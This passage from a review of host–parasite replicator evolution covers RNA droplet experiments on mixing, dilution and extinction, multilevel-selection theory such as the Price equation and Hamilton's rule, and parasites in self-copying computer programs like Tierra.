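### Why the two populations oscillate

In the long runs, Bansho and colleagues started with 1 nM of hosts and no parasites, and repeated the five-hour round 19 times. Parasites appeared within 5 to 10 hours in both bulk and droplets, and reached about 100 times the hosts' concentration. Copying then almost stopped, and the dilutions reduced both hosts and parasites.

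In bulk, the concentrations of both RNAs fell until the researchers could no longer detect them, and neither recovered in five further rounds. In droplets, the decline ended after 45 hours. Hosts were then down to about 0.001 nM, or one for every 400 droplets, but parasites had become rare enough for some hosts to be in droplets without them. Both populations grew until hour 70 and then fell again.

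The cycle resembles that of predators and prey, and Laurent and colleagues' model with a fixed dilution oscillates similarly. Parasites overwhelm the hosts, dilution reduces both, and the hosts recover first. In the simulations that accompanied the experiment, 36 combinations of starting concentrations all led to the same cycle, so the oscillation did not depend on which of them the run began with.

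The comparison with the bulk experiment tests both benefits of a droplet at once. In bulk, parasites reduced the hosts to such low numbers that the last ones had too little replicase around them to start again, even if every parasite had then disappeared. Parasites alone therefore do not explain the collapse in bulk.

### Hosts that evolved resistance

When Bansho and colleagues continued the droplet run to 215 hours, the low points in the hosts' cycle rose. The first two were near 0.001 nM, but the third was about a hundred times higher and the fourth about a thousand times higher. At times hosts outnumbered parasites, though the measurements may have underestimated the parasites, because they sometimes showed up clearly on a gel when their recorded concentration was low.

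To find out what had evolved, the researchers mixed a host from hour 215 with a hundred times as many parasites. It multiplied to almost the same amount as the parasite, while the original host could hardly multiply under the same conditions. They then purified the replicases of both hosts and tested each with both kinds of host RNA. With the original replicase, the parasite outcompeted whichever host was present. With the evolved replicase, which differed at four positions, hosts multiplied and the parasite remained undetectable. Most of the resistance therefore came from changes in the enzyme, not from the host's quality as a template.

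Maynard Smith thought selection could not favour this kind of improvement in a well-mixed hypercycle. Droplets allowed selection to favour it by keeping the better enzyme near the RNA that encodes it.

The resistance evolved unevenly. Several mutations that most hosts carried at hour 120 were rare by hours 155 to 170 and common again after hour 195. Bansho and colleagues suggest that the parasites kept changing which hosts did best. The dominant parasite also seemed to change and change back, but the team sequenced only a few parasites at each time point.

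### A model of washout and mixing

Stirring has opposite effects on a host. It carries hosts into fresh droplets, where they can multiply, but it brings parasites to them as well. Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2018), in *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles*, simulated this trade-off. With H hosts, P parasites and enough nutrients for N molecules, the numbers in one droplet change as

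dH/dt = k_H H² (N − H − P)/N

dP/dt = k_P H P (N − H − P)/N

Both equations contain an extra factor H because hosts do the copying. The model uses k_H = 0.091 and k_P = 0.480 per minute, based on the team's earlier measurements. Per molecule, parasites multiply 5.3 times as fast as hosts, so they increase about 39-fold while the hosts double. A host alone in a droplet with N = 60 fills it with 60 hosts within the 15 minutes allowed for copying. If the droplet also starts with one parasite, it ends up with about two hosts and 58 parasites. Each host also has a 0.0002 probability per cycle of giving rise to a new parasite.

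After copying, the program removes a fixed fraction of the droplets at random and replaces them with droplets that contain only nutrients. It then picks two droplets at random, pools their contents and randomly divides the molecules between them. It does this a set number of times, and that number divided by the number of droplets is the mixing intensity, Mc.

With 6,000 droplets, half of them replaced in each cycle, the result did not simply get better or worse as mixing increased:

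| Mixing intensity (Mc) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | Hosts die out because they spread too slowly |
| 1/2 | Hosts and parasites persist |
| 1 | Parasites destroy the hosts after about 60 cycles |
| 3 | Hosts and parasites persist, with large oscillations |

The first threshold depends on how fast hosts spread when they are rare. A droplet full of hosts then usually mixes with an empty one, producing two host droplets. Since each mixing event involves two droplets, the number of host droplets grows by a factor of about e^(2Mc) per cycle. At Mc = 1/3 this factor is 1.95, just short of the twofold growth needed to replace the losses. At Mc = 1/2 it is 2.7, so hosts spread fast enough, while parasites still spread too slowly to invade every droplet that contains hosts.

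A droplet takes part in an average of two mixing events per cycle at Mc = 1 and six at Mc = 3. At Mc = 1, parasites invade all the droplets. Hosts survive at Mc = 3 because mixing can also separate molecules that are already together. If a droplet with one host and 58 parasites repeatedly pools with empty droplets and splits, the host has less than a one in ten million chance of being free of parasites after two such events, but a 40 per cent chance after six.

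This way of escaping needs many empty droplets. With only 100 droplets, the system died out under almost all conditions. With 1,500 or 3,000, the second range of sustainable mixing appeared, and with 6,000 the two ranges partly merged, although the gap at Mc = 1 remained when half the droplets were replaced. Bansho and colleagues' experiment had around 10 billion droplets, so even at one host per 400 droplets, about 25 million hosts remained to start the recovery.

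Adding nutrients helped hosts survive only up to a point. In simulations with 1,000 droplets, raising the nutrient level N from 5 to 20 widened the range of conditions in which hosts survived. At N = 30, however, parasites began to destroy some populations, and at N = 100 hosts survived in only a narrow range of conditions. A droplet with more nutrients produces more hosts, and therefore more new parasites. Once a parasite is inside, the droplet also produces more parasites for the host to escape.

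Furubayashi and Ichihashi counted a system as sustainable if it lasted 500 cycles, a limit they call arbitrary. The parasites in their model never improved. The model shows that hosts can withstand the repeated appearance of the same parasite even though droplets neither divide nor compete, but it could not reveal a slow decline caused by evolution.

### From 120 rounds to a continuous flow

The experiment in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* ran for 120 five-hour rounds (600 hours), which allowed time for evolution. It used about two billion droplets, with a fivefold dilution and vigorous mixing by a homogeniser each round. It began with six billion identical hosts, and parasites were detectable within two rounds. If copying had stopped, the dilutions would have removed the last host after about 14 rounds, but hosts persisted to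 the end, alongside parasites that continued to evolve. This was a single run, but it is much stronger evidence for coexistence than a few rounds without a collapse.

Ichihashi's group needed about 200 days to run an earlier experiment with 1,000 hours of replication by hand, so they built a machine. *Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system* (Yoshiyama, Ichii and colleagues, 2018) describes the machine, a droplet flow reactor with two small tanks. The first tank makes fresh droplets at 2°C and feeds them steadily into the second, where RNA multiplies at 36°C in some 10 billion droplets. Old droplets leave the second tank at the same rate, about a fifth of its volume per hour. A magnetic stirrer makes the droplets fuse and split.

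An earlier version of the droplet system sustained replication for only a few hours, which Yoshiyama and colleagues attribute to overly strong stirring. In the new version, they could control the stirring. They stirred for 3 seconds in every 60 in one run and for 5 seconds in every 25 in the other. Both runs lasted more than 400 hours, with irregular oscillations.

A host from the end of the gently stirred run multiplied faster than the original when alone, but barely multiplied when parasites were present. A host from the strongly stirred run was no faster than the original when alone, but multiplied much better than it when parasites were present. This difference would be expected if stronger stirring brought hosts and parasites together more often, but Yoshiyama and colleagues reported one run at each setting and warn that it could have another cause.

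### Extinction in a 5,000-hour experiment

Yukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, ran a droplet flow reactor for more than 5,000 hours, or 1,600 generations. They started it with some of the RNA from the group's earlier manual experiment, in which several kinds of host and parasite had come to coexist stably. Most of this diversity disappeared, and in the later stages replication frequently died out.

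The reactor also kept the droplets separated by oil, but it diluted and gently stirred the mixture continuously. In the manual procedure, droplets stayed undisturbed for five hours, then 20 per cent of the mixture was transferred to fresh solution and everything was stirred at once.

Yukawa and colleagues tested how RNAs from the experiment multiplied together, and concluded that diversity was lost mainly because frequent dilution shortened the reaction time. They also attributed the extinctions to the appearance of highly competitive parasites and the dominance of hosts that had become worse at multiplying.

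The University of Tokyo's account, in AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction*, emphasizes mixing. According to this account, frequent mixing held back the hosts' replication, which reduced their concentration and diversity. The smaller population may then have accumulated harmful mutations through genetic drift, which is change due to chance rather than selection. These mutations would have lowered the concentration further, until the population died out.

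The two explanations overlap. A host needs time to build up replicases before much copying can happen. Bansho and colleagues measured about 0.35 replicase molecules per host per minute for their original RNA, so a single host would make about 50 in two and a half hours and 100 in five. Because these replicases accumulate, the total copying they do at first grows with the square of the time, so half the time allows only a quarter of the copying. Frequent dilution interrupts this buildup by removing droplets early. Frequent mixing can also interrupt it, since a host whose droplet fuses with an empty one and splits again keeps only about half of its replicases.

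The two procedures can dilute by the same average amount and still have different effects. Replacing 80 per cent of the droplets every five hours corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.32 per hour. In a reactor with that rate, half the droplets would leave within about two hours and only a fifth would remain after five. In the condition given earlier, hosts in the reactor would have a smaller G for the same D.

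The reactor changed both the dilution and the stirring, so comparing it with the manual runs cannot separate their effects. Doing so would require reactor runs that vary one and keep the other fixed. The tests on individual RNAs support the shorter reaction time as the cause of the lost diversity. The role of drift is less certain. Drift usually overrides selection only when a mutation's disadvantage is smaller than about one divided by the population size. In a population of 25 million, like that at the low points in Bansho and colleagues' experiment, drift could spread only mutations with almost no effect. If drift did cause the decline, the population must at times have been far smaller.

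Selection might also have favoured poor hosts directly. A host that multiplies slowly could still have outcompeted others in the presence of the parasites around at the time. The advantage of the resistant host from the strongly stirred reactor likewise depended on parasites being present. When a new kind of parasite appeared, the population would have been left with slow hosts and no effective resistance.

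Whatever caused the extinctions, the experiment shows that compartments and a large number of droplets do not guarantee survival once hosts and parasites evolve together. The extinctions came late, and Yoshiyama and colleagues' runs in a similar reactor lasted less than a tenth as long, so those runs do not show whether their hosts would have survived for 5,000 hours.

### What droplets keep from one round to the next

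Frequent mixing may have contributed to these extinctions, but an experiment published in PNAS in April 2026 found a case where less mixing was riskier. In *Compositional memory matters for early molecular systems*, Barnabe Ledoux, Ryo Mizuuchi and colleagues studied how much of a droplet's composition survives a round of stirring, which they call compositional memory.

Droplets that mix only partially keep some of their earlier differences. Suppose that in each round a droplet replaces a fraction m of its contents with the average contents of all the others. Any difference from the average then shrinks to 1 − m of its former size. After five rounds of mixing, about a third of the difference is left if m is 0.2, but only 0.03 per cent if m is 0.8. Copying adds new differences in every round, so the balance between copying and mixing determines how varied the droplets are.

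Ledoux and colleagues built a model in which mixing could take any value from none to nearly complete. They used fluorescent molecules to measure how far stirring actually evened out the droplets' contents, and matched the result to the model's mixing parameter. Then they let a host and a parasite multiply at different levels of mixing.

According to *分子の「混ざり方」と「過去の状態」が振る舞いを左右* (2026), a summary of the study from Mizuuchi's university, Waseda, parasites tended to gain an advantage when mixing was weak. With enough mixing, hosts and parasites ended up in separate droplets more often, and the hosts persisted more easily. Stronger dilution of the droplets also helped the hosts. These results matched the model.

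Weak mixing is bad for a host that already shares its droplet with parasites, because the host stays with them. Furubayashi and Ichihashi's model showed the same effect in its upper range of mixing, where hosts survived by being separated from parasites. In its lower range, enough hosts were already in droplets without parasites, and moderate mixing protected them. So whether a little more mixing helps depends partly on how many hosts are still in parasite-free droplets.

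The study's longer experiment included four RNAs, both hosts and parasites, and all four persisted through their cycles. Earlier work had led researchers to expect this coexistence but had not explained it. The model reproduced the cycles when mixing was intermediate, which suggests that the four types depended on droplets keeping some but not all of their composition.

These findings do not contradict the 5,000-hour experiment. Ledoux and colleagues varied how thoroughly the droplets mixed and tested the effect on known RNAs, whereas the RNAs in the reactor were stirred gently but continuously and had time to evolve. Strong dilution also favours hosts by reducing the number of parasites per droplet, but only if enough copying time follows. According to Waseda University, it is still unknown how mixing affects evolution over long periods and whether other kinds of compartment behave the same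 way.

### Droplets that leak

Oil keeps RNA inside a water droplet until the droplet fuses with another. More natural compartments may not retain RNA as well. Ledoux and colleagues note that temporary compartments prevent useless strands from taking over only if they are tight enough to keep molecules from leaking out. *Brave new RNA world(s)*, a 2026 review, likewise describes exchange between compartments as setting how fast parasites spread.

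Coacervates, membrane-free droplets that form when large molecules separate out of a solution, are a much-discussed type of compartment. They concentrate RNA and its building blocks, which would help replicases find templates. But Aman Agrawal and colleagues found in 2024 that untreated coacervate droplets exchange RNA within minutes, while droplets exposed to distilled water keep their RNA separate.

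In a system like Ichihashi's, exchange between droplets within minutes would be far too fast. If parasites entered each droplet at an average of one per hour, a host that started without parasites would have a 0.7 per cent chance of still having none after five hours. At an average of one every 50 hours, the chance would be 90 per cent. Leakage also lets out short strands, and replicases if they are small enough, so a host would lose some of the benefit of its own enzyme.

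A perfectly sealed droplet would also fail unless it could divide. Its hosts would use up their nutrients, and the next dilution would remove them, as happened in the 2018 model when mixing was too weak. Hosts need to reach fresh droplets often enough to replace those they lose, then stay free of parasites there long enough to multiply by more than the dilution factor. The manual procedure separated these steps by mixing the droplets vigorously for a short time, then leaving them undisturbed for five hours. In a reactor that stirs every minute, or in a coacervate that leaks, hosts have to spread and multiply at the same time, while parasites keep arriving.

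## Group size, migration and local competition

Droplets, protocells and travelling waves preserve cooperators only if groups with many cooperators outgrow the others by enough to offset what parasites gain inside each group. In 1970, George Price published an equation that measures both effects on the same scale.

### Gains among groups and losses within them

Take several groups of equal size. Let p_i be the share of cooperators in group i, w_i the factor by which the group grows, and Δp_i the change in its share of cooperators. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, write the Price equation as

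w̄ Δp = cov(w_i, p_i) + mean(w_i Δp_i)

where w̄ is the average growth and Δp is the change in the cooperators' share of the whole population. The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators grow more, so it measures the gain among groups. The last term averages the changes within groups, with more weight on the groups that grew more.

The equation can explain the earlier example of two groups of ten, in which a parasite leaves 1.5 times as many copies as a cooperator in the same group.

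| | Cooperators before | Growth | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 8.8-fold | 72.7% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 2.8-fold | 14.3% |
| Both together | 50% | 5.8-fold | 58.6% |

The covariance is 0.9 and the within-group term is −0.4. Dividing both by 5.8 gives a gain of 15.5 percentage points among groups and a loss of 6.9 within them, for an overall rise of 8.6 points. If cooperators had made up half of each group at the start, the covariance would be zero and their share would fall by 10 points.

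Gardner's (2008) primer on the Price equation points out that it holds for any set of things that undergoes change. The equation describes one round exactly, but because it is so general, predicting the next round requires a separate account of how new groups form.

Chuang and colleagues tested one such process with two strains of *Escherichia coli*. One strain, the producers, released a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in both strains. With the antibiotic present, non-producers outgrew producers in every mixed culture, but cultures with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled ten cultures with different starting mixtures, the producers' overall share rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

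They then let chance create the differences by founding 288 cultures with an average of two to three cells each. After five rounds of growth and pooling, producers had risen from 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent. If the cultures grew until they ran out of room, those with few producers caught up in size, and the advantage of groups with more producers disappeared. The experiment followed two known strains for only five rounds, so it provides little evidence about what happens when new non-producers keep appearing.

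Waves have no fixed boundaries, so it is less clear what counts as a group. Hogeweg describes a method that Hilje Doekes and Rutger Hermsen published in 2024. It measures the covariance between a trait and the number of offspring in areas of different sizes. Selection may favour a trait at one scale and oppose it at another.

### Assortment and competition between neighbours

Groups can differ in this way only if cooperators tend to meet other cooperators, a tendency called assortment. In the two groups above, the average cooperator belongs to a group with 68 per cent cooperators, counting itself, and the average parasite to one with 32 per cent. The difference, 0.36, is one measure of relatedness, R. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours help when

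Rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to those it helps. Gardner shows that this rule and the division into gains among groups and losses within them are two ways of describing the same selection.

Replicators that move slowly stay near their relatives, which raises R. But relatives that stay together also compete with each other, so slow movement does not always favour cooperation, as Taylor (1992) showed in *Altruism in viscous populations*.

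Taylor's model has many patches, each with room for n breeding adults. A helper pays c and provides a total benefit b, shared equally by everyone on the patch, including itself. Each offspring stays on the patch with probability s or moves to a distant one, and then all the offspring on a patch compete for its n places. For asexual individuals, the helper's total effect on its relatives is

−c + Rb − s²R(b − c)

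The last term is the loss from crowding. Help produces b − c extra offspring, and a fraction s of them stay on the patch. Each one that stays takes a place from a competitor. With probability s, that competitor was also born on the patch and is therefore related to the helper.

With four adults per patch and 90 per cent of offspring staying, R is about 0.64. Selection would favour help once b exceeded 1.6c without the crowding term, but b has to exceed 4c when that term is included. If every offspring left, R would fall to 0.25 and the threshold would still be 4c. Taylor found that, in general, selection favours help only if b/n > c, which means the helper's own share of the benefit must exceed the cost. The extra help to relatives and the extra competition among them cancel exactly, whatever the patch size or the rate of movement.

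Local competition cancels the benefit of local help only if every patch has a fixed number of places. Local help can produce a larger population when replicases spread into empty space, or when a protocell's daughters replace protocells elsewhere.

Selection can also favour helping when offspring help each other just before they disperse, a case Taylor considered. If four founders have 25 offspring each, the patch holds 100 individuals, but selection still favours helping when b exceeds 4c, even though each helper's own share of the benefit may be only 0.04c. The threshold depends on the number of founders because that number determines how closely related the group is. In Chuang and colleagues' cultures, likewise, a few founders multiplied and their descendants helped each other before the researchers pooled them.

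### A rule for networks

In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, replaced patches with a network. Each individual occupies one site and has k neighbours. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. Cooperation is favoured, in the sense that a single cooperator takes over the population more often than chance alone would allow, if

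b/c > k

On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

The rule holds under "death–birth" updating, in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site with chances proportional to their fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that when a cooperator and a defector (an individual that doesn't help) compete for a site, the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. The cooperator therefore gains an extra b but loses ck by helping its k neighbours, so it has the advantage when b > ck.

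Under "birth–death" updating, an individual reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Selection then never favours cooperation. A cooperator and a defector at the boundary have equal numbers of cooperating neighbours, because the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, but only the cooperator loses fitness by helping. If individuals instead imitate successful neighbours or keep their own strategy, the threshold is k + 2.

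Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find it troubling that results depend so much on whether birth or death comes first, since natural populations follow neither order strictly. According to *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, however, the effect of structure depends on whether selection acts on the first or second individual chosen, regardless of which one reproduces and which one dies. Structure makes no difference if selection acts on the first, chosen from the whole population, but it can help cooperators if selection acts on the second, chosen among neighbours.

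Taylor's cancellation suggests why. Under death–birth updating, competitors for an empty site are usually two steps apart, so competition extends further than help. Under birth–death updating, a helper's offspring displace the same neighbours that it helped. Most grid models of hypercycles and replicases resemble the death–birth case, because molecules decay at random and their neighbours compete to fill the gap.

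The rule assumes that helping has only a small effect on fitness, so it can't give a threshold for parasites that leave a hundred times as many copies as cooperators. It also leaves out new mutants.

### A rule for groups that divide

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, derived a similar rule for m groups with at most n members each. Members reproduce according to their payoffs, and a full group occasionally splits and replaces another group chosen at random. If groups rarely split and selection is weak, cooperation is favoured when

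b/c > 1 + n/m

A single cooperator must first take over its own group, and that group must then take over the others. The cooperator's disadvantage within its group counts in proportion to cn, and the group's advantage over other groups counts in proportion to (b − c)m. The advantage outweighs the disadvantage when (b − c)m > cn, or equivalently when b/c > 1 + n/m. With 100 groups of ten (m = 100, n = 10), b has to exceed only 1.1c. With ten groups of 100, it has to exceed 11c.

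In the limit where groups rarely split, one type has time to take over each group before the group divides. The rule therefore hardly depends on the random segregation that restores good mixtures in the stochastic corrector model.

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, each group competes equally with all the others. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, arranged groups in a ring and compared this global competition with local competition, in which a new group usually replaces a neighbour. With more than three groups, local competition always raised the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) that cooperation needed, because cooperative groups tended to have cooperative neighbours and so competed with each other.

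In their formulas, the required b/c is inversely proportional to 1 + (n − 1)R when competition is global and to 1 + (n − 1)R − nR₁ when it is local, where R₁ is the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. For groups of ten with R = 0.5 and R₁ = 0.3, local competition reduces the term from 5.5 to 2.5, so the required b/c more than doubles. The absence of local competition may be another reason why Shah and colleagues' independent protocells did so well. Takeuchi and Hogeweg's vesicles, by contrast, had to compete with their neighbours.

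### Groups that form at random and dissolve

Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, studied groups that last one round. Groups of n form at random from a pool, and each cooperator gives up c to produce a benefit rc for its group. Groups with more cooperators then produce more offspring, and all the offspring return to the pool.

If the benefit goes only to the other members, asexual cooperators always decline. While they are rare, their share shrinks by a factor of 1 − c per round, however large r is. Random grouping creates differences among groups, but it doesn't give a cooperator more cooperative companions than a parasite has. If the helper receives an equal share of the benefit, rare cooperators multiply by

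1 − c + rc/n

per round, which is above 1 when r > n. With five members and a cost of 0.1, cooperators gain 2 per cent per round at r = 6 and lose 2 per cent at r = 4.

Mariano and Fontanari (2024), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, found the same threshold for replicators that produce an enzyme and free riders that use it: the producer's reward has to equal what it loses by producing the enzyme. In Zadorin and Rondelez's model of temporary compartments, active molecules won at every group size because they lost nothing by being active.

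Fontanari and Santos also found an exception in which even help that goes only to others can spread, provided each offspring needs two different parents from the same group. In groups of two, a mixed pair must reproduce together, so the selfish partner can't outbreed the cooperator. Replicators copied from a single template don't have this protection.

Members of these groups don't multiply before they help each other. In droplets, a few founders first produce many descendants, so Taylor's point about timing applies and selection can favor help among the descendants.

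### Group size and the supply of mutants

Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, added mutation. Their groups split at random when they exceed n members, and each replicator has a heritable degree of altruism. Under weak selection, the average altruism changes per generation by about

s_a v_a − s_w v_w

Here v_a is the variance among groups and v_w the variance within them, while s_a and s_w measure how strongly selection favours altruism among groups and opposes it within them. Larger groups and more frequent mutation both tip the balance towards cheating. If μ is the mutation rate, the two levels of selection balance when

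nμ^α = constant

The exponent α measures how far a lower mutation rate can make up for larger groups. If α is 1, halving the mutation rate allows groups twice as large. If α is one-half, the rate has to fall to a quarter of its original value to allow the same doubling, and if α is near zero, lowering the rate hardly helps.

As selection weakens, α approaches zero for a trait that varies by small degrees and 1 for an all-or-nothing trait. Mutation adds variation to the graded trait without pushing groups in any direction. When the trait is all-or-nothing, mutation pushes every group towards an equal mixture of altruists and cheats, which makes groups more alike and gives selection within them more variation to act on.

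A replicase that loses all its activity through one copying error is closer to the all-or-nothing case. For weak selection, a formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived, converted to average group size, puts the balance at

average group size = s_a / (4 s_w μ)

If selection is equally strong at both levels, the formula gives a limit of 250 members at a mutation rate of one in a thousand and 25 at one in a hundred. It assumes that cheats mutate into altruists as often as altruists mutate into cheats. Mutations disable replicases far more often than they repair them, so the real limit for parasites is probably lower.

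Simulated protocells in *Evolutionarily stable disequilibrium* showed a scaling exponent of about one-half along the boundary where evolution began to oscillate. Takeuchi and colleagues saw a similar oscillation in the lineages that survived. Groups grew and gradually lost altruism, then shrank until chance left a few highly altruistic members, and the groups began to grow again. The scaling law describes short-term evolution, and Takeuchi and colleagues leave testing whether real populations follow it to future experiments.

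### What migration changes

Migration makes groups more alike, which reduces the covariance in the Price equation and increases the losses within groups. If the two groups of ten first replace a fifth of their members with an average sample of the whole population, cooperators gain only 1.6 points instead of 8.6. If the groups replace more than about a quarter, cooperators decline.

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, migration raises the threshold to

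b/c > 1 + z + n/m

where z is the average number of migrants that a group sends out during its lifetime. For 100 groups of 20, three migrants per lifetime raise the required b/c from 1.2 to 4.2. Migration also raises both thresholds in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model. The extra disadvantage of local competition is greatest at intermediate rates: with almost no migration, each group contains a single type nearly all the time, and with very frequent migration, neighbouring groups are no more alike than distant ones.

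Migration doesn't change Taylor's threshold, because it weakens assortment and local competition equally. The network rule assumes that individuals stay in place. Movement would bring each one into contact with more others, which probably has much the same effect as a larger k. The scaling law also assumes no migration. Migration should reduce the largest sustainable group size, because a parasite that enters a clean group does the same damage as one that arises there. In Fontanari and Santos's model, groups already mix completely after every round, so further migration would matter only if parasites moved between groups while the groups were still growing.

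Rare migration can help cooperators. Pichugin and colleagues (2015) explain that cooperative groups produce more individuals and so send out more migrants. This advantage has to outweigh cooperative groups' greater vulnerability to takeover by a defector.

### Measuring the difference between delay and resistance

Whether a structured population resists parasites or only delays them depends largely on five quantities that experimenters can measure:

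- the time parasites need to overrun a group (T_p)
- the time a group needs to produce a replacement group (T_g)
- the rate at which parasites migrate into a clean group (M)
- the number of founders, which determines the chance (φ) that an infected group produces a clean one
- the rate at which new parasites arise in a clean group (u)

A rough calculation combines them. A clean group stays clean for an average time of 1/(u + M), and then survives for T_p as an infected group. If it produces new groups at a steady rate throughout, the number of clean successors it leaves is

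(1/(u + M) + φT_p) / T_g

Clean groups can persist if this number is above 1 when there is room for new groups, and they die out if it is below 1. In the invented cases below, a group produces a new group every 10 hours, a new parasite arises in a clean group every 10 hours on average, and half of an infected group's members are parasites.

| Parasites migrating in | Founders | Time to overrun a group | Clean successors |
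|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 hours | 1.13 |
| One every 20 hours | 4 | 20 hours | 0.79 |
| One every 20 hours | 2 | 20 hours | 1.17 |
| One every 20 hours | 2 | 5 hours | 0.79 |

If the number of clean groups is multiplied by 0.79 each generation, the population can still look healthy for a long time. Starting from a million clean groups, the last one disappears after about 59 generations of groups. Starting with a thousand times as many adds only about 30 generations.

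Near the threshold, chance delays the outcome further. In Mariano and Fontanari's simulations of two competing replicators in a well-mixed population, the time until one took over grew with the logarithm of population size when one had a clear advantage, but in proportion to population size when they were evenly matched. An experiment that waits for a collapse may therefore have to run far longer than one that measures the five quantities.

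The last row of the table shows why experimenters would need to repeat the measurements as the replicators evolve. If a parasite overruns groups in 5 hours instead of 20, the outcome changes from resistance back to delay, even though the founders, the migration rate and the supply of new parasites stay the same.

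## Self-copying computer programs

Most of the models described so far treat copying as a single event with a given rate. When the replicators are computer programs, copying is a series of instructions, any of which can mutate, so parasites and defences can take forms the experimenters did not plan.

### Parasites in Tierra

The first well-known parasites among self-copying programs evolved in Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built. In an earlier experiment by Steen Rasmussen, programs overwrote their neighbours while copying themselves, and according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, the populations quickly died. In Tierra, a program can read and run its neighbours' code but cannot overwrite it.

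In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program finds its own parts by searching for short patterns that label them. A single mutation can turn the label for the copying routine into the label for the end of the program. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and produces an offspring without the copying routine. When this offspring searches for the missing routine, it can find a neighbour's and run that.

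"Local" in Tierra means within reach of this search, which usually covered 200 to 400 instructions in each direction, at most about 1.3 per cent of the memory. When hosts became rare, most parasites had none within reach, so their searches failed. Tierra tends to remove error-making programs first, so the parasites died and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as hosts and parasites later did in Ichihashi's droplets.

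A parasite in Tierra runs the host's copying routine on its own processor time, so the host loses only space. An RNA replicase, by contrast, can copy only one strand at a time. The search limit therefore matters more in Tierra, because without it every parasite in memory could use the same host.

Hosts 79 instructions long evolved resistance to the first parasites, and parasites 51 instructions long evolved the ability to exploit these hosts. Other hosts became hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code redirected the parasite's processor to copy the hyper-parasite. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) distinguishes the parasites, which took information, from the hyper-parasites, which took processor time, a kind of energy.

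The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, which made it possible for neighbouring programs to evolve cooperation. These programs could replicate only next to similar ones, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheaters of only 27 instructions still invaded by sitting between two cooperating programs and capturing control as it passed.

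### Programs that copy each other

Ray's hosts copy themselves, whereas a replicase copies other molecules. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, used a system closer to RNA. Its replicators are strings of symbols, some of which are instructions. When two strings bind, one runs its program and copies the other one symbol at a time, so a shorter string takes less time to copy.

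The researchers wrote the first replicator by hand, as a string of 65 symbols, and placed 100 copies on a grid of 12,500 cells. A string could bind only to strings in the eight cells around it, and a new copy needed an empty cell nearby. Copying errors almost immediately produced short parasites, which could bind to a replicator but had lost the code for copying.

Of 20 runs, 12 ended in extinction. The other eight were still going after two million time steps, long enough for travelling waves to form, as in the RNA models. In earlier well-mixed versions, parasites could destroy the population at any time. Local interaction seems to have made survival possible here, but some of the earlier work also limited the energy available for running instructions, so mixing may not be the only difference.

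The surviving replicators evolved to copy more slowly. Before copying its partner, a replicator rewrote its own code symbol by symbol, which affected only the time taken and the number of mutations. In a simplified example, a replicator has 60 symbols, a parasite has 20, and copying takes one step per symbol, so a parasite is copied in a third of the time. If the replicator first spends 60 steps rewriting itself, the total is 120 steps to copy a replicator and 80 to copy a parasite, and the parasite's speed advantage falls from 3 times to 1.5 times.

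This delay would be hard to maintain in a well-mixed population, because it would weaken parasites for every replicator but hold back only the slow one. Maynard Smith's objection applies here too. On a grid, the replicators that benefit are more likely to be the slow replicator's relatives. Here the replicator changed in a way that made the parasite less of a threat, whereas in Takeuchi and Hogeweg's waves the parasite itself became milder.

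Replicators also evolved a check on their partners. In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined most closely, the copying program passed control to the partner string and continued only if the partner passed it back. Existing parasites lacked the instruction to do this, but new parasites soon had it because they arose as damaged copies of replicators that carried the check. Replicators then evolved further checks, until only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved a parasite.

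With so few parasites left, selection no longer maintained the checks, so replicators lost them and parasites returned. A defence that nearly eliminates parasites can therefore undermine itself if it burdens replicators and copying errors keep producing new parasites. The researchers argued in an interview with Sternlieb (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasites*, that such failures would probably stay local because neighbouring communities would take over a failing community's space.

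Some runs also produced hypercycles of two strings, neither of which could copy its own kind.

### Programs that steal energy

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) tested whether cooperation could evolve without neighbours. They built on *Computational Life* (2024), in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that self-copying programs can arise from random code.

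The simulation begins with 16,384 programs, each a string of 32 random bytes. In every round, each program receives 24 units of energy and joins a partner to form a loop of 64 bytes. Both programs run at once, and either can write anywhere on the loop. Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and each program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy. At the end of the round, the loop splits into two programs of 32 bytes. A program replicates by writing its own code over its partner's, and an efficient program needs 11 bytes of code to do this.

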